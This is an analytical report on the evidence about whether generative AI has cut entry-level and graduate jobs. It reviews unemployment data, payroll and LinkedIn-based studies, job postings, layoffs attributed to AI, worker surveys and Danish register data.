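Much of the public debate has concerned a chart comparing recent graduates' unemployment rate with that of all workers. Two days after Altman's interview, *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates* (Zahn, 2026) reported New York Fed data putting the rates at 5.6 percent for recent graduates and 4.2 percent for all workers. Four years earlier, they had been nearly identical. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) plotted the gap as a twelve-month average and found it the widest since the data began in 1990. An earlier article, excerpted in Angry Bear's *Job Market for the Young, Educated Workers*, gave a "strong interpretation" of such a chart, saying it was what one would expect "if firms replaced young workers with machines".

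One objection is that the reversal came too early. Olson dates it to early 2019, and Raderman, in *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*, to late 2018, about four years before ChatGPT. Generative AI therefore can't be why graduates lost their old advantage over the average worker, but it could still be part of the reason the gap has grown since 2022.

Brad Hershbein, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, also objected to the comparison with the overall unemployment rate. In an interview in December 2026, he called the attention to graduates' higher rate "misleading", according to the Upjohn Institute's *How is the job market for new college grads* (2026). Most workers are older than 27 and already have a job. When employers hire little and dismiss few people, those workers tend to keep their jobs while people looking for a first job struggle to find one, with or without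 AI. In *Class of 2026* (2026), the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, names the low rate of hiring as a major cause of graduates' difficulties.

Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) reports that recent graduates still have lower unemployment than their age group as a whole, though the advantage is shrinking. It adds that their unemployment is higher than that of graduates of all ages, and that this gap seems to be widening, which fits the age pattern in the ADP records.

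Even the shrinking advantage over non-graduates is hard to interpret, because many non-graduates have left the labour force. Waldron's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage* reports that the share of young people without degrees who were working or looking for work fell by 2.6 percentage points between 2006 and 2025, compared with 0.8 points for young graduates. The Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox makes the same point in the title of *College grads struggle to find jobs. Non-grads are giving up* (2026).

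If 80 out of 100 young non-graduates are in the labour force and 8 of them are unemployed, their unemployment rate is 10 percent. If three of the eight give up looking for work, the rate falls to 5 out of 77, or 6.5 percent, although nobody has found a job. Graduates would then seem to have lost ground to non-graduates, but only because fewer non-graduates were being counted. Young people outside the labour force may be finding it harder to get back in. The San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026) reports that people who are neither working nor looking have become less likely to move into a job over the past three years, and that younger and less-educated people account for the decline. However, non-graduates giving up their search can't explain why graduates' own unemployment rate has also risen.

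### How hiring can fall while unemployment stays flat

In 2025, commentators drew opposite conclusions from unemployment data and payroll data. Thompson wrote that he had considered the debate settled, with AI probably not to blame for young people's problems, until the first ADP results made him reconsider. Both kinds of data can be right, as we can see by imagining a cohort of 100 recent graduates and a one-fifth cut in hiring for jobs exposed to AI.

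| Where the 100 graduates are | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed office jobs | 45 | 36 |
| Other jobs | 40 | 46 |
| Unemployed and looking | 5 | 5 |
| Want a job but not looking | 2 | 3 |
| In further study | 8 | 10 |
| Unemployment rate | 5.6% | 5.7% |

Suppose nine graduates miss out on exposed jobs. Six take other work, two stay in education and one stops looking. The unemployment rate is the number looking for work divided by the number working or looking, so it goes from 5 out of 90 to 5 out of 87 and barely changes. A payroll study of the same cohort would find 20 percent fewer people in exposed jobs and 15 percent more in other jobs, which puts exposed employment about 30 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with other jobs. The 19 percent gap in the ADP sample is therefore compatible with Fairlie and Wu's flat unemployment rate and with Massenkoff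 and McCrory's finding of little change in unemployment among exposed workers.

Other statistics would count some of these nine people. Fairlie and Wu's wider measure would include the one who stopped looking for work, and would rise from 7.6 to 8.9 percent. It would leave out the two in further study because it excludes anyone enrolled.

The six graduates who took other jobs might show up in the underemployment rate, but only if those jobs don't require a degree. Suppose 35 of the 85 working graduates were underemployed before the cut, and all six moved from graduate jobs into jobs that don't require a degree. Underemployment would rise from 41 to 50 percent. The New York Fed's series combines graduates of six different ages, so one such cohort would raise it by only about 1.5 points, but several in a row would raise it much more. EPI found that underemployment had risen only slightly over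 three years, which is some evidence against a large shift of graduates from exposed office jobs into work such as bar and shop jobs. Graduates who missed out on office jobs may have found other graduate jobs, for example in teaching or health care, or fewer may have missed out than the payroll records suggest.

Unemployment can also mislead in the opposite direction, by rising when employers hire as many people as before. This may happen if 100 graduates compete for the jobs that 95 competed for the year before. The unemployment rate depends on both the number of jobs and the number of people who want them, so it is a poor measure of how many jobs AI has eliminated.

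The unemployment rate is a better measure of how many graduates have been left without work than of AI's effect on entry-level jobs. If employers had cut half of the 45 exposed jobs in the cohort, and everyone who missed out had kept looking without success, unemployment would have reached about 30 percent. The actual rates of 5 to 8 percent support Altman if he meant that AI had not left a large share of graduates unemployed, but they don't show whether AI has had little effect on entry-level work. The figures available in May 2026 were less favourable to him than the later ones. Graduate unemployment was then more than 1.5 percentage points higher than three years earlier, and the data showing that it had eased came out only in the autumn.

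## Job postings, résumés and company spending on AI

The evidence discussed so far doesn't show which employers use AI. If AI caused the decline in young office workers, the decline should be largest at employers that use it. Several research teams have tested this by identifying those employers from their job advertisements or software spending, but they disagree even on whether AI use lowers or raises the number of young workers.

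### Companies that advertise for AI specialists

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, the Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) looked for adopters of generative AI among about 281,000 US firms. They first released the study in August 2025. The latest version is dated 6 May 2026, twenty days before Altman spoke, but its data end in March 2025.

The data come from Revelio Labs, a company that collects LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. A profile lists a person's employers, job titles and dates, so counting the profiles that show a job at a firm in a given month gives an estimate of its workforce. Revelio also assigns each job to one of seven seniority levels, based on the job, the person's earlier career and their age. Hosseini and Lichtinger count the two lowest levels as junior and the rest as senior, which is closer to "entry-level" than a measure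 based on age alone.

The researchers searched 199 million job advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model". They then used a language model to pick out the advertisements for people who would build generative AI into a firm's work, which they call "GenAI integrator" jobs. They found 131,845 of these, fewer than one advertisement in a thousand, and counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it had posted at least one. The 10,433 adopters make up 3.7 percent of the firms in the sample but account for 16 percent of its jobs.

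From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. Starting in early 2023, it fell at adopters by about 9 percent relative to other firms within six quarters. Junior employment at the other firms stayed roughly level, so much of the relative decline was an actual drop at adopters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to do so. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm, which controls for anything that affects the whole company, also shows a relative decline of about 9 percent. The losses were concentrated in occupations with high AI exposure.

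Adopters hired fewer juniors, as ADP's clients did. Relative to other firms, their hiring fell by 4.0 juniors per quarter after the start of 2023, and the number they lost fell by 1.1. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the fall in hiring as about 80 percent, which looks like an overstatement. They divide 4.0 by 5.06, which appears to be the average number of junior hires across all firms in the sample, but adopters are about five times as large as the others. Their descriptive statistics imply that the average adopter hired about 15 juniors a quarter, so the fall was closer to 25 percent. That also fits the employment result better. A net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter for nine quarters comes to 26 people, or about 12 percent of the roughly 225 juniors at an average adopter.

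The timing is harder to explain, because well over half of the adopters posted their first integrator job in 2024 or 2025, but junior employment at adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023. Many of these firms had apparently cut junior hiring a year or more before they looked for someone to install the technology. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped filling jobs they expected AI to take over, and note that companies mentioned AI three times as often in earnings calls by the second quarter of 2023. They acknowledge that their data can't test this explanation, and that the decline may prove temporary if managers overestimated AI.

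They also lined firms up by the date of their first integrator advertisement. Junior employment was flat for the two years before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8 percent lower after two years. This is better evidence that adoption matters, but it is hard to reconcile with the first result, because if late adopters contributed to the fall in 2023, their junior employment should have been falling before they advertised.

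Something else may therefore have affected the same companies. Nearly a quarter of adopters are in the information sector, which includes software and media, compared with 6 percent of other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger control for industry trends and find no sign that adopters are unusually sensitive to interest rates. Remote work is another possible cause. Lambert and Schindler find that it can explain the fall in the junior share of hiring in exposed jobs, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

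### Companies that pay for AI

Five weeks after Altman's interview, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, using data through February 2026. The study matched payment records from Ramp, which handles companies' card spending and bills, to Revelio's profiles for 21,559 US firms. It counted a firm as an AI adopter once the firm had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, and Simon works for Revelio.

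The researchers divided adopters by their AI spending per employee in those first three months. The heavy spenders, the top third, paid an average of about $34 per employee a month, and the light spenders paid about $3. The researchers then compared each group with firms that had not yet started spending on AI but would later spend at a similar rate.

Over the two years after adoption, heavy spenders had on average 10.2 percent more employees than the comparison firms, and 12.0 percent more entry-level employees. Light spenders showed no statistically significant change in either number. The entry-level share of the workforce rose by 1.1 percentage points at heavy spenders and fell by 0.5 points at light spenders.

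The 12 percent figure applies to very few jobs. The average heavy spender had 27 employees before adopting AI, ten of them in entry-level jobs, while the average light spender had 193, including 100 in entry-level jobs. Multiplying by the number of firms gives about 16,500 entry-level workers at heavy spenders and 397,000 at light ones. So about 96 percent of the adopters' entry-level jobs were at companies where Kharazian and colleagues found no growth. They estimated a fall of 1.7 percent at those companies, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. That is hard to reconcile with a decline like the 9 percent Hosseini and Lichtinger found, but it isn't evidence that AI creates junior jobs.

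It is also doubtful that AI caused the growth at heavy spenders. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) questions whether such low spending could have produced so much hiring. A firm with 27 employees that spends $34 a month per employee on AI spends about $900 a month in total. Hiring 10% more staff would add nearly three people and cost about $28,000 a month at these firms' average salary. A cheap tool can make expansion worthwhile, but a start-up that has just raised money will buy software and hire people at the same time.

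The data give some support to this second explanation. A third of all adopters had venture capital backing, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted. The typical heavy spender had already grown by 8.9 percent in the year before adoption. Heavy spenders' headcount differed significantly from that of the comparison firms in three of the eleven pre-adoption months that Kharazian and colleagues checked. The estimated gain also keeps growing, to about 57 percent after two years, though few firms had used AI for that long. Among individual sectors, only information shows a statistically significant gain.

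The heavy spenders' $34 a month comes to about $400 a year, which may not be much. In a survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026), more than half of firms expected to spend at most $200 per employee on AI in 2026, but the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. The Ramp results may therefore be weak evidence about companies that invest enough in AI to do without junior staff.

### Opposite results from the same profiles

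Both studies count employees from Revelio's profiles and define entry-level jobs as Revelio's two lowest seniority levels. The difference in their results must come mainly from which firms they classify as AI adopters, what they compare those firms with, and the period of the comparison.

| | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Kharazian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of adoption | An advertisement for a generative AI specialist | Three months of payments for AI |
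| Adopters' average size | 546 employees | 144 employees |
| Comparison group | Firms without such an advertisement | Firms that adopted later |
| Data end | March 2025 | February 2026 |
| Entry-level employment | Down about 9% | Up 12% at heavy spenders, no clear change at light ones |

Growing firms adopt AI more often, so the choice of comparison group can by itself make AI appear to affect headcount. In Kharazian and colleagues' data, light spenders' total headcount fell 0.6 percent relative to later adopters but rose 6.5 percent relative to firms that never adopted. The researchers prefer the first comparison because light spenders had been growing faster than the never-adopters well before they bought any AI.

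Troubled firms can bias the result in the other direction. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports that, in a survey of about 1,200 firms, 41.9 percent of those with falling revenue expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring. Among firms whose revenue was neither steadily rising nor steadily falling, the share was 28.5 percent. A company that is losing customers may freeze hiring and turn to AI to save money, and researchers would then attribute to AI a freeze that would have happened anyway.

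Researchers also can't be sure which companies have adopted AI. A job posting for an AI specialist reveals a deliberate project, but postings miss the many offices where employees simply use a chatbot, which Hosseini and Lichtinger call "silent" adoption. Ramp's records miss free accounts and anything a company pays for by other means. Kharazian and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey that put the share of firms using AI at 18 percent around the end of 2025, and an Atlanta Fed survey of executives that put it at 78 percent. Mistakenly including AI users in the comparison group usually makes the measured effect smaller.

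Adopters and their competitors also affect each other, which would be a problem even with perfect data on adoption. In the invented cases below, an adopter and a rival each start with 100 junior employees.

| What happens | Juniors at adopter | Juniors at rival | Adopter relative to rival | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter takes customers from rival | 110 | 85 | +29% | −5 |
| Rival hires the juniors the adopter doesn't | 90 | 110 | −18% | 0 |
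| Rival uses AI too, unnoticed | 90 | 90 | 0% | −20 |

In the first case, a study would link AI to junior hiring even though junior jobs had disappeared. In the second, it would show a large decline even though no jobs had been lost overall, and in the third it would miss the largest loss of the three. Hosseini and Lichtinger warn, for similar reasons, that their results don't carry over directly to the whole economy. We therefore can't use either the 9 percent decline or the 12 percent rise to work out how many entry-level jobs AI had eliminated by May 2026. The Danish research is another reason for caution because, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, employment changes in Denmark were unrelated to whether employers encouraged the use of AI.

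### How well profiles measure employment

LinkedIn profiles are an imperfect record of who works where. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) compares Revelio's LinkedIn-based headcounts with the employment companies disclose in their annual reports, for a sample of mostly large firms that use the programming platform GitHub. The correlation is 0.76 for the number of employees but only 0.58 for the year-to-year change, which studies of AI adoption depend on. A correlation of 0.58 means that the changes in one source account for about a third of the variation in the other.

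Errors of this sort average out over thousands of firms if they are random, but some aren't. LinkedIn overrepresents managers and professionals, and probably underrepresents the call-centre and clerical workers among whom the Current Population Survey shows the clearest decline. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that this imbalance hardly changed between 2021 and 2025, so it is unlikely to have caused the decline they report, but it limits which entry-level jobs they can describe.

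People also update their profiles late, so a graduate who has started work but not yet listed the job is missing from the count. If new employees are slower to update than established ones, junior employment will seem to fall in the most recent months of any such dataset. Hosseini and Lichtinger downloaded the job histories again in April 2026, more than a year after their study period ended, to catch jobs added late.

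### Spending on freelancers

Companies can stop using freelancers without dismissing anyone, so AI may replace freelance work before it replaces employees. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, January 2026) tested this with Ramp's payment records up to the third quarter of 2025. It covers firms that paid for freelancers through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022.

More than half of the firms that used these freelance marketplaces in the spring of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. Stevens grouped firms by the share of their spending that went to freelancers before ChatGPT. Relative to the firms that had relied on freelancers least, those that had relied on them most cut the share they spent on freelancers by 15 percentage points and raised the share they spent on OpenAI and Anthropic by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates that each dollar cut from freelance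 spending was accompanied by about three cents more spending on AI, although dividing these two rounded figures gives about five. For the group with the second-highest reliance on freelancers, the estimate is 30 cents. Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between three and 30 cents.

Stevens interprets this as firms replacing labour with much cheaper software. Some probably did, but the method would produce a similar pattern even if none had. Firms that spent unusually heavily on freelancers in one quarter of 2022 were likely to spend less later, because projects end. A company stops paying a designer once its new website is finished, whether or not it subscribes to ChatGPT. Stevens also notes that the heaviest users' spending on freelancers had been significantly higher in late 2021, so it may already have been falling before ChatGPT's release. The payment data also can't show whether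 a firm that dropped its freelancers hired a junior employee to do the work instead.

### What job advertisements can show

Job advertisements show what employers want sooner than employment figures do, and they also describe the work. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, May 2026) examined how that work had changed. The researchers sampled 9.4 million of the 188 million US advertisements posted online between January 2021 and June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each sampled advertisement and assess whether generative AI could greatly reduce the time those tasks take.

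The average AI exposure of advertised jobs rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. Wang and colleagues split the decline into two main parts, changes in the mix of jobs advertised and changes in the tasks within each job. For example, if half of all advertisements are for analysts, with an exposure score of 0.6, and half are for nurses, with a score of 0.2, the average is 0.4. If analysts drop to 40 percent of advertisements and nurses rise to 60 percent, the average falls by 0.04. If the mix stays the same but employers remove some exposed tasks from the analysts' job and its score drops to 0.55, the average falls by 0.025.

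From the third quarter of 2023 onward, the changing mix of jobs accounted for 52 percent of the decline, changes in tasks within jobs for 39.5 percent, and the two occurring together for the rest. The mix accounted for 71 percent of the decline in senior advertisements. In junior ones, changes in tasks also mattered a good deal, and a count of eliminated jobs would not capture them. Hosseini and Lichtinger similarly found that at firms adopting AI, tasks exposed to it became rarer in advertisements for junior jobs but not for senior ones, though the junior result is only marginally significant.

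These percentages describe the average content of advertisements, so they would be the same if the number of advertisements had doubled or halved. They also don't isolate the effect of AI. Exposure peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when technology companies were still hiring heavily. A later drop in advertisements for programmers would have lowered the average with or without AI.

Studies disagree on whether companies that use AI post fewer jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting AI had posted fewer jobs than other firms since early 2023. But they measure the change from each firm's level in the last months of 2021, near the height of the post-pandemic hiring boom, so a firm that had been hiring unusually fast would show a large fall. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, published in August, found no reduction at firms or in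 industries that use AI more. They conclude that AI did not cause even a modest part of the national slowdown in job postings. However, they looked only at total postings, and a company can advertise as many jobs as before while seeking fewer beginners. SIEPR reports that postings for software developers have recently been growing faster than others, but that figure also covers all levels of experience.

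The number of job advertisements can differ from the number of jobs. One advertisement can cover ten vacancies, and an employer may advertise the same vacancy several times or leave an advertisement up to collect applications without hiring anyone. Firms also fill many junior jobs through internships and campus recruiting without advertising each one. Hosseini and Lichtinger excluded the 1 percent of firms with the most advertisements per hire because many turned out to be agencies recruiting for other companies.

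AI probably makes the count of job advertisements even less reliable, because a manager can now produce a polished one in a minute. If a company posts 100 advertisements and hires 80 people one year, then posts 110 and hires 70 the next, its advertisements rise by 10 percent while its hiring falls by 12.5 percent. A recovery in advertisements during 2026 therefore doesn't show that employers were hiring as many beginners as before.

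## Layoffs, and what employers and workers report

Some employers say outright that AI is replacing jobs, so those losses don't have to be estimated from payrolls or job advertisements. Announced layoffs are the evidence that best fits Altman's word "eliminated", because they involve existing jobs that employers have said they will cut. But an employer's stated reason may not be the real one, and companies rarely announce decisions not to hire.

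### The four companies Reuters named

HSBC, Amazon, Standard Chartered and Commonwealth Bank were among the companies that had said AI was replacing some of their jobs, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal.

On 19 May 2026, a week before Altman spoke, the London-based bank Standard Chartered said it would cut 15 percent of its corporate function jobs by 2030. More than 52,000 people hold such jobs, according to Aaj News' *StanChart to cut over 7,000 jobs* (2026), so the cut comes to about 7,800. The chief executive, Bill Winters, denied that this was cost cutting and said the bank was replacing "lower-value human capital" with investment. After a backlash, he told staff in a memo that reports had taken the remark "out of context", according to Alliance News' *Standard Chartered CEO Winters says AI comments taken "out of context"* (2026). He did not withdraw the planned cuts.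 The same strategy aimed to raise profitability and lower costs relative to income, so saving money was evidently part of the purpose.

Amazon's executives gave conflicting reasons for the roughly 14,000 corporate job cuts the company announced in October 2025. Its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, told employees that current AI was "the most transformative technology we've seen since the internet", according to CRN's *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says 'AI' Innovation Reason For 'Reducing Roles'*. When Amazon reported its quarterly results, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and blamed the company's culture (CRN's *Amazon Layoffs* quotes the remark).

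A second round of layoffs in January 2026 brought Amazon's total to 30,000, nearly a tenth of its corporate workforce. ARY News' *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI* reports that this time Galetti spoke of "reducing layers" and removing bureaucracy. Amazon has also said it hired too many people during the pandemic, when its workforce doubled, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Removing layers usually means removing managers, so the largest of these cuts is weak evidence that AI is eliminating junior jobs.

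In March 2026, Bloomberg's *HSBC 'mulls deep job cuts from multiyear AI-fueled overhaul'* (2026) reported from unnamed sources that the bank was considering changes that could affect around 20,000 jobs, just under a tenth of its staff, but that the assessment was at an early stage. The plan covered three to five years. It could include leaving vacancies unfilled and selling parts of the business, according to Free Malaysia Today's *HSBC mulls deep job cuts as AI overhaul unfolds* (2026). Jobs that leave HSBC through a sale aren't lost to AI, and may continue under the new owner. In May the chief executive, Georges Elhedery, told staff that generative AI "will destroy certain jobs and will create new jobs", according to Daily Sabah's *HSBC CEO appeals to staff not to fight AI*.

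Commonwealth Bank had already reversed one of its AI cuts. In July 2025 it said it no longer needed 45 call-centre jobs because a new voice bot was reducing calls. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* reports that employees said calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank conceded that workloads had risen and that it still needed the jobs. Matt Comyn, who would interview Altman nine months later, said the bank had apologised to the staff, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). The case involved few jobs, but it shows that a company can announce AI cuts before it knows whether the software can do the work.

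### The US count of cuts attributed to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts US employers announce each month and sorts them by the reasons employers give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the total for January to November 2026 at 692,510, down 41 percent from the same months of 2025. Employers cited AI for 142,393 of these cuts, or about 21 percent, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

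A year earlier the count was 54,694, less than 5 percent of the total, according to BenefitsPRO (2025). Cuts attributed to AI have since grown to 2.6 times that number, while AI's share of all cuts has more than quadrupled. The share rose faster because other cuts fell, especially in government, where a wave of federal layoffs had inflated the 2025 total. If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, the 142,393 attributed to AI would have been 12 percent of the total.

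Some of this was public when Altman spoke. AI was the most common reason for job cuts announced in March 2026, accounting for 15,341, or 25 percent, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*.

But announced cuts are a small fraction of all job endings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) estimates that 5.2 million people left or lost jobs in October 2026, and that employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million of them. The table compares these figures with the average of about 12,900 cuts a month that employers attributed to AI.

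| | Monthly number | AI-attributed cuts as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Announced job cuts, January to November average | 63,000 | 21% |
| Layoffs and discharges, October | 1.6 million | 0.8% |
| All separations, October | 5.2 million | 0.25% |

AI-attributed cuts are therefore about one in five announced cuts but only one in 400 separations. The second figure understates AI's role if unannounced layoffs also involve AI. Announced cuts equal only about 4 percent of layoffs and discharges, since most dismissals never make the news. If AI were behind 21 percent of all layoffs and discharges, about 330,000 people would be losing their jobs to it every month. That is very unlikely, because unannounced layoffs include builders between projects and waiters at failing restaurants. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) also reports that the layoff rate across the economy was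 only 1 percent in October, near its historic low.

The monthly count is also erratic. Employers cited AI for 1,265 cuts in October 2026 and 20,992 in November. Much of the jump probably came from Procter & Gamble, which said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 and named AI among the reasons. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company is based, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. Product supply means making and shipping goods, so few of the affected jobs are likely to be entry-level office jobs, and many will still exist in 2029.

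Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record, and Allstate cited AI as a factor. But Irwin reports that vacancies in finance and insurance rose by 162,000 in October. Although not every vacancy leads to a hire, the announcements don't establish that the whole sector was shedding staff.

### Why the stated reason may be wrong

A company has good reason to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, because investors would rather hear that it is automating than that it hired too many people or is losing customers. Challenger records the employer's explanation without verifying it, and some of the announced cuts never happen.

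Employers also have reasons to avoid blaming layoffs on AI. Employees, shareholders and a former president of Singapore criticized Winters, and Commonwealth Bank ended up before a tribunal. Executives who saw this may prefer to call their next cuts "restructuring". Nobody knows whether this bias is larger than the opposite one, so we can't sensibly adjust the 142,393 up or down.

An employer may announce job cuts honestly without explaining how it will make them. Standard Chartered plans to cut 7,800 jobs over four years, or about 1,950 a year. Suppose that a tenth of its 52,000 corporate function staff, or 5,200 people, leave each year anyway (an invented rate, for illustration). The bank could then meet its target without dismissing anyone, by leaving fewer than two in five of those vacancies unfilled. Existing employees would keep their jobs, and the cuts would mostly affect people the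 bank would otherwise have hired.

A smaller company could do the same without announcing it, and Challenger would not count it. This is the main gap in layoff figures, since young office workers in ADP's payroll records had become less likely to leave their jobs, and their numbers fell because firms hired too few replacements. Challenger also counts announced hiring plans, but about 72 percent of those in 2026 were for seasonal work, which reveals little about graduate recruitment.

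### What companies report in surveys

Surveys can capture some of these unannounced reductions, because a manager asked whether headcount fell can count jobs the company left vacant. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the following year. In the 2026 survey, published in August, only 14 percent said it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*.

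So Altman wasn't alone in expecting more job losses by mid-2026 than occurred. The respondents were no more cautious in 2026, when 39 percent expected a reduction in the next year, 43 percent expected little or no change and 10 percent expected an increase. If these forecasts overestimate reductions as much as the previous year's did, fewer than half of the expected reductions will happen, though one earlier miss is weak evidence.

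These percentages count organisations, so they don't show how many jobs disappeared. If 14 out of 100 equally large companies each cut 3 percent of their staff, total employment across the 100 would fall by about 0.4 percent, compared with 4.2 percent if each cut 30 percent. The headcount figures also don't separate junior jobs from senior ones. The survey described in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* asked about entry-level hiring, but the answers were forecasts.

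McKinsey advises companies on AI, and people who answer a survey about AI are probably more likely than others to work at companies that use it, which would tend to raise the share reporting any effect. Managers may also struggle to estimate what headcount would have been without AI, particularly in a year when they were hiring cautiously for other reasons.

### What workers report

Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 employed US adults between 30 July and 4 August 2026. The survey asked them whether they had lost a job since 2023 "due to AI, such as AI's automation of your previous job's tasks". *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) reports that about 3 percent said yes, 95 percent said no and the rest weren't sure. Roughly 6 percent said they had found a job that didn't exist before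 AI, and about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. Dixon, who describes himself as an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few had lost jobs.

SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) calculates that 3 percent of the 163.2 million employed Americans would be about 4.9 million people, with a range of about 3.4 to 6.5 million from sampling error alone. Challenger has attributed only 214,218 cuts to AI since 2023. Unannounced layoffs could explain part of the difference, but so could mistaken answers. Three percent of the 1,250 people surveyed is about 38, and if 2 percent of the sample misread the question or clicked carelessly, they would account for 25 of those 38. The survey is precise enough to rule out that a tenth of employed Americans believe they have lost a job to AI, but not to distinguish reliably between one million people and five million.

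Workers often don't know why they lost a job, and what they say about AI's role depends heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2025 survey of 139 Americans who had lost a job in the past year, 13 percent thought AI had played a role, according to Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI*. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 6 to 20 percent. A year later, CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026) reported a far higher share. Only 22 percent of the workers in that survey said their employer had confirmed AI's role, according to SmarterArticles, so most of those who blamed AI did so without that confirmation. SmarterArticles also reports that when Gallup asked laid-off workers for the primary reason, 1 percent named AI or automation.

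Fear of losing a job to AI is much more common than actually losing one. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average US worker sees a 20 percent chance of losing their job to AI within two years. That is about 10 percent a year, more than ten times the annual rate implied by Dixon's figure of 3 percent since 2023.

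Dixon surveyed only people with jobs and acknowledges this as a limitation, but it probably makes little difference to the 3 percent figure. With unemployment at 4.1 percent, even if one in ten unemployed people had lost a job to AI, including them would raise the figure only to about 3.3 percent. The question leaves out far more of the entry-level problem than the sample does, because graduates who never got a first office job have not lost one to AI and would truthfully answer no.

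## Evidence from outside the United States

Altman was speaking to an Australian audience, but nearly all the evidence so far comes from the United States. Some other countries have better data. ADP's payroll records cover only its clients, and the Quarterly Workforce Indicators don't record occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that the ideal source would cover all employment at frequent intervals and include each worker's age and occupation. Denmark and Norway keep records close to this ideal, and researchers have linked the Danish records to surveys of who uses AI.

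### Danish workplaces that encourage AI

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in late 2023 and again in late 2024. Each time they invited 115,000 people and got about 25,000 complete responses. The respondents came from 11 occupations with high AI exposure, including accountants, office clerks, customer support specialists, lawyers and software developers. Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation.

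*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, May 2025) reported that chatbots had minimal economic effects. The newest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, March 2026), uses data through December 2024 and rules out average effects on earnings or recorded hours larger than 2 percent in either direction. Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9 percent where employers encouraged chatbot use and 4 percent where they didn't. But these users had already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so the difference reflects who chose to use chatbots.

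The 2026 version also shows that early-career employment in Denmark fell in several exposed occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing. The early-career share of employment had been about 8 percent, and it fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard tested whether it fell further at workplaces that encourage employees to use chatbots, and found no difference. Their margin of error rules out an extra fall of more than a third of a percentage point. About 43 percent of workplaces encourage chatbot use, so the most that these workplaces' use of AI could have contributed to the national decline is

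0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

That is less than a quarter of the 0.6-point fall. A third of a point is only about 4 percent of the early-career share, while Hosseini and Lichtinger found a 9 percent relative decline in junior jobs at US companies that advertised for AI specialists.

This tests the AI explanation more directly than comparing occupations does. If higher interest rates led every accounting firm to employ 10 percent fewer young accountants, while hospitals kept employing as many young nurses, comparing the two occupations would show a 10 percent relative decline in exposed work, which researchers might attribute to AI. Comparing accounting firms that encourage chatbots with those that don't would show no difference. If firms were cutting junior jobs because chatbots did the work, the second comparison should also show a relative decline at the firms that encourage chatbots.

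Danish workplaces that encourage chatbot use are also fairly similar to those that don't. Within an occupation, the characteristics that Humlum and Vestergaard could observe, such as a firm's age, size and productivity, explain only 1.3 percent of the variation in whether employers encourage chatbot use. By contrast, many of the US companies that researchers classified as AI adopters were technology firms or fast-growing start-ups.

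Danish employers seem to have used the saved time mostly to get other work done. In all, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent it on other tasks. About 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks where the employer promoted chatbots, compared with roughly 8 percent where it did not. The new tasks included checking AI output and, for teachers, detecting homework students had produced with AI.

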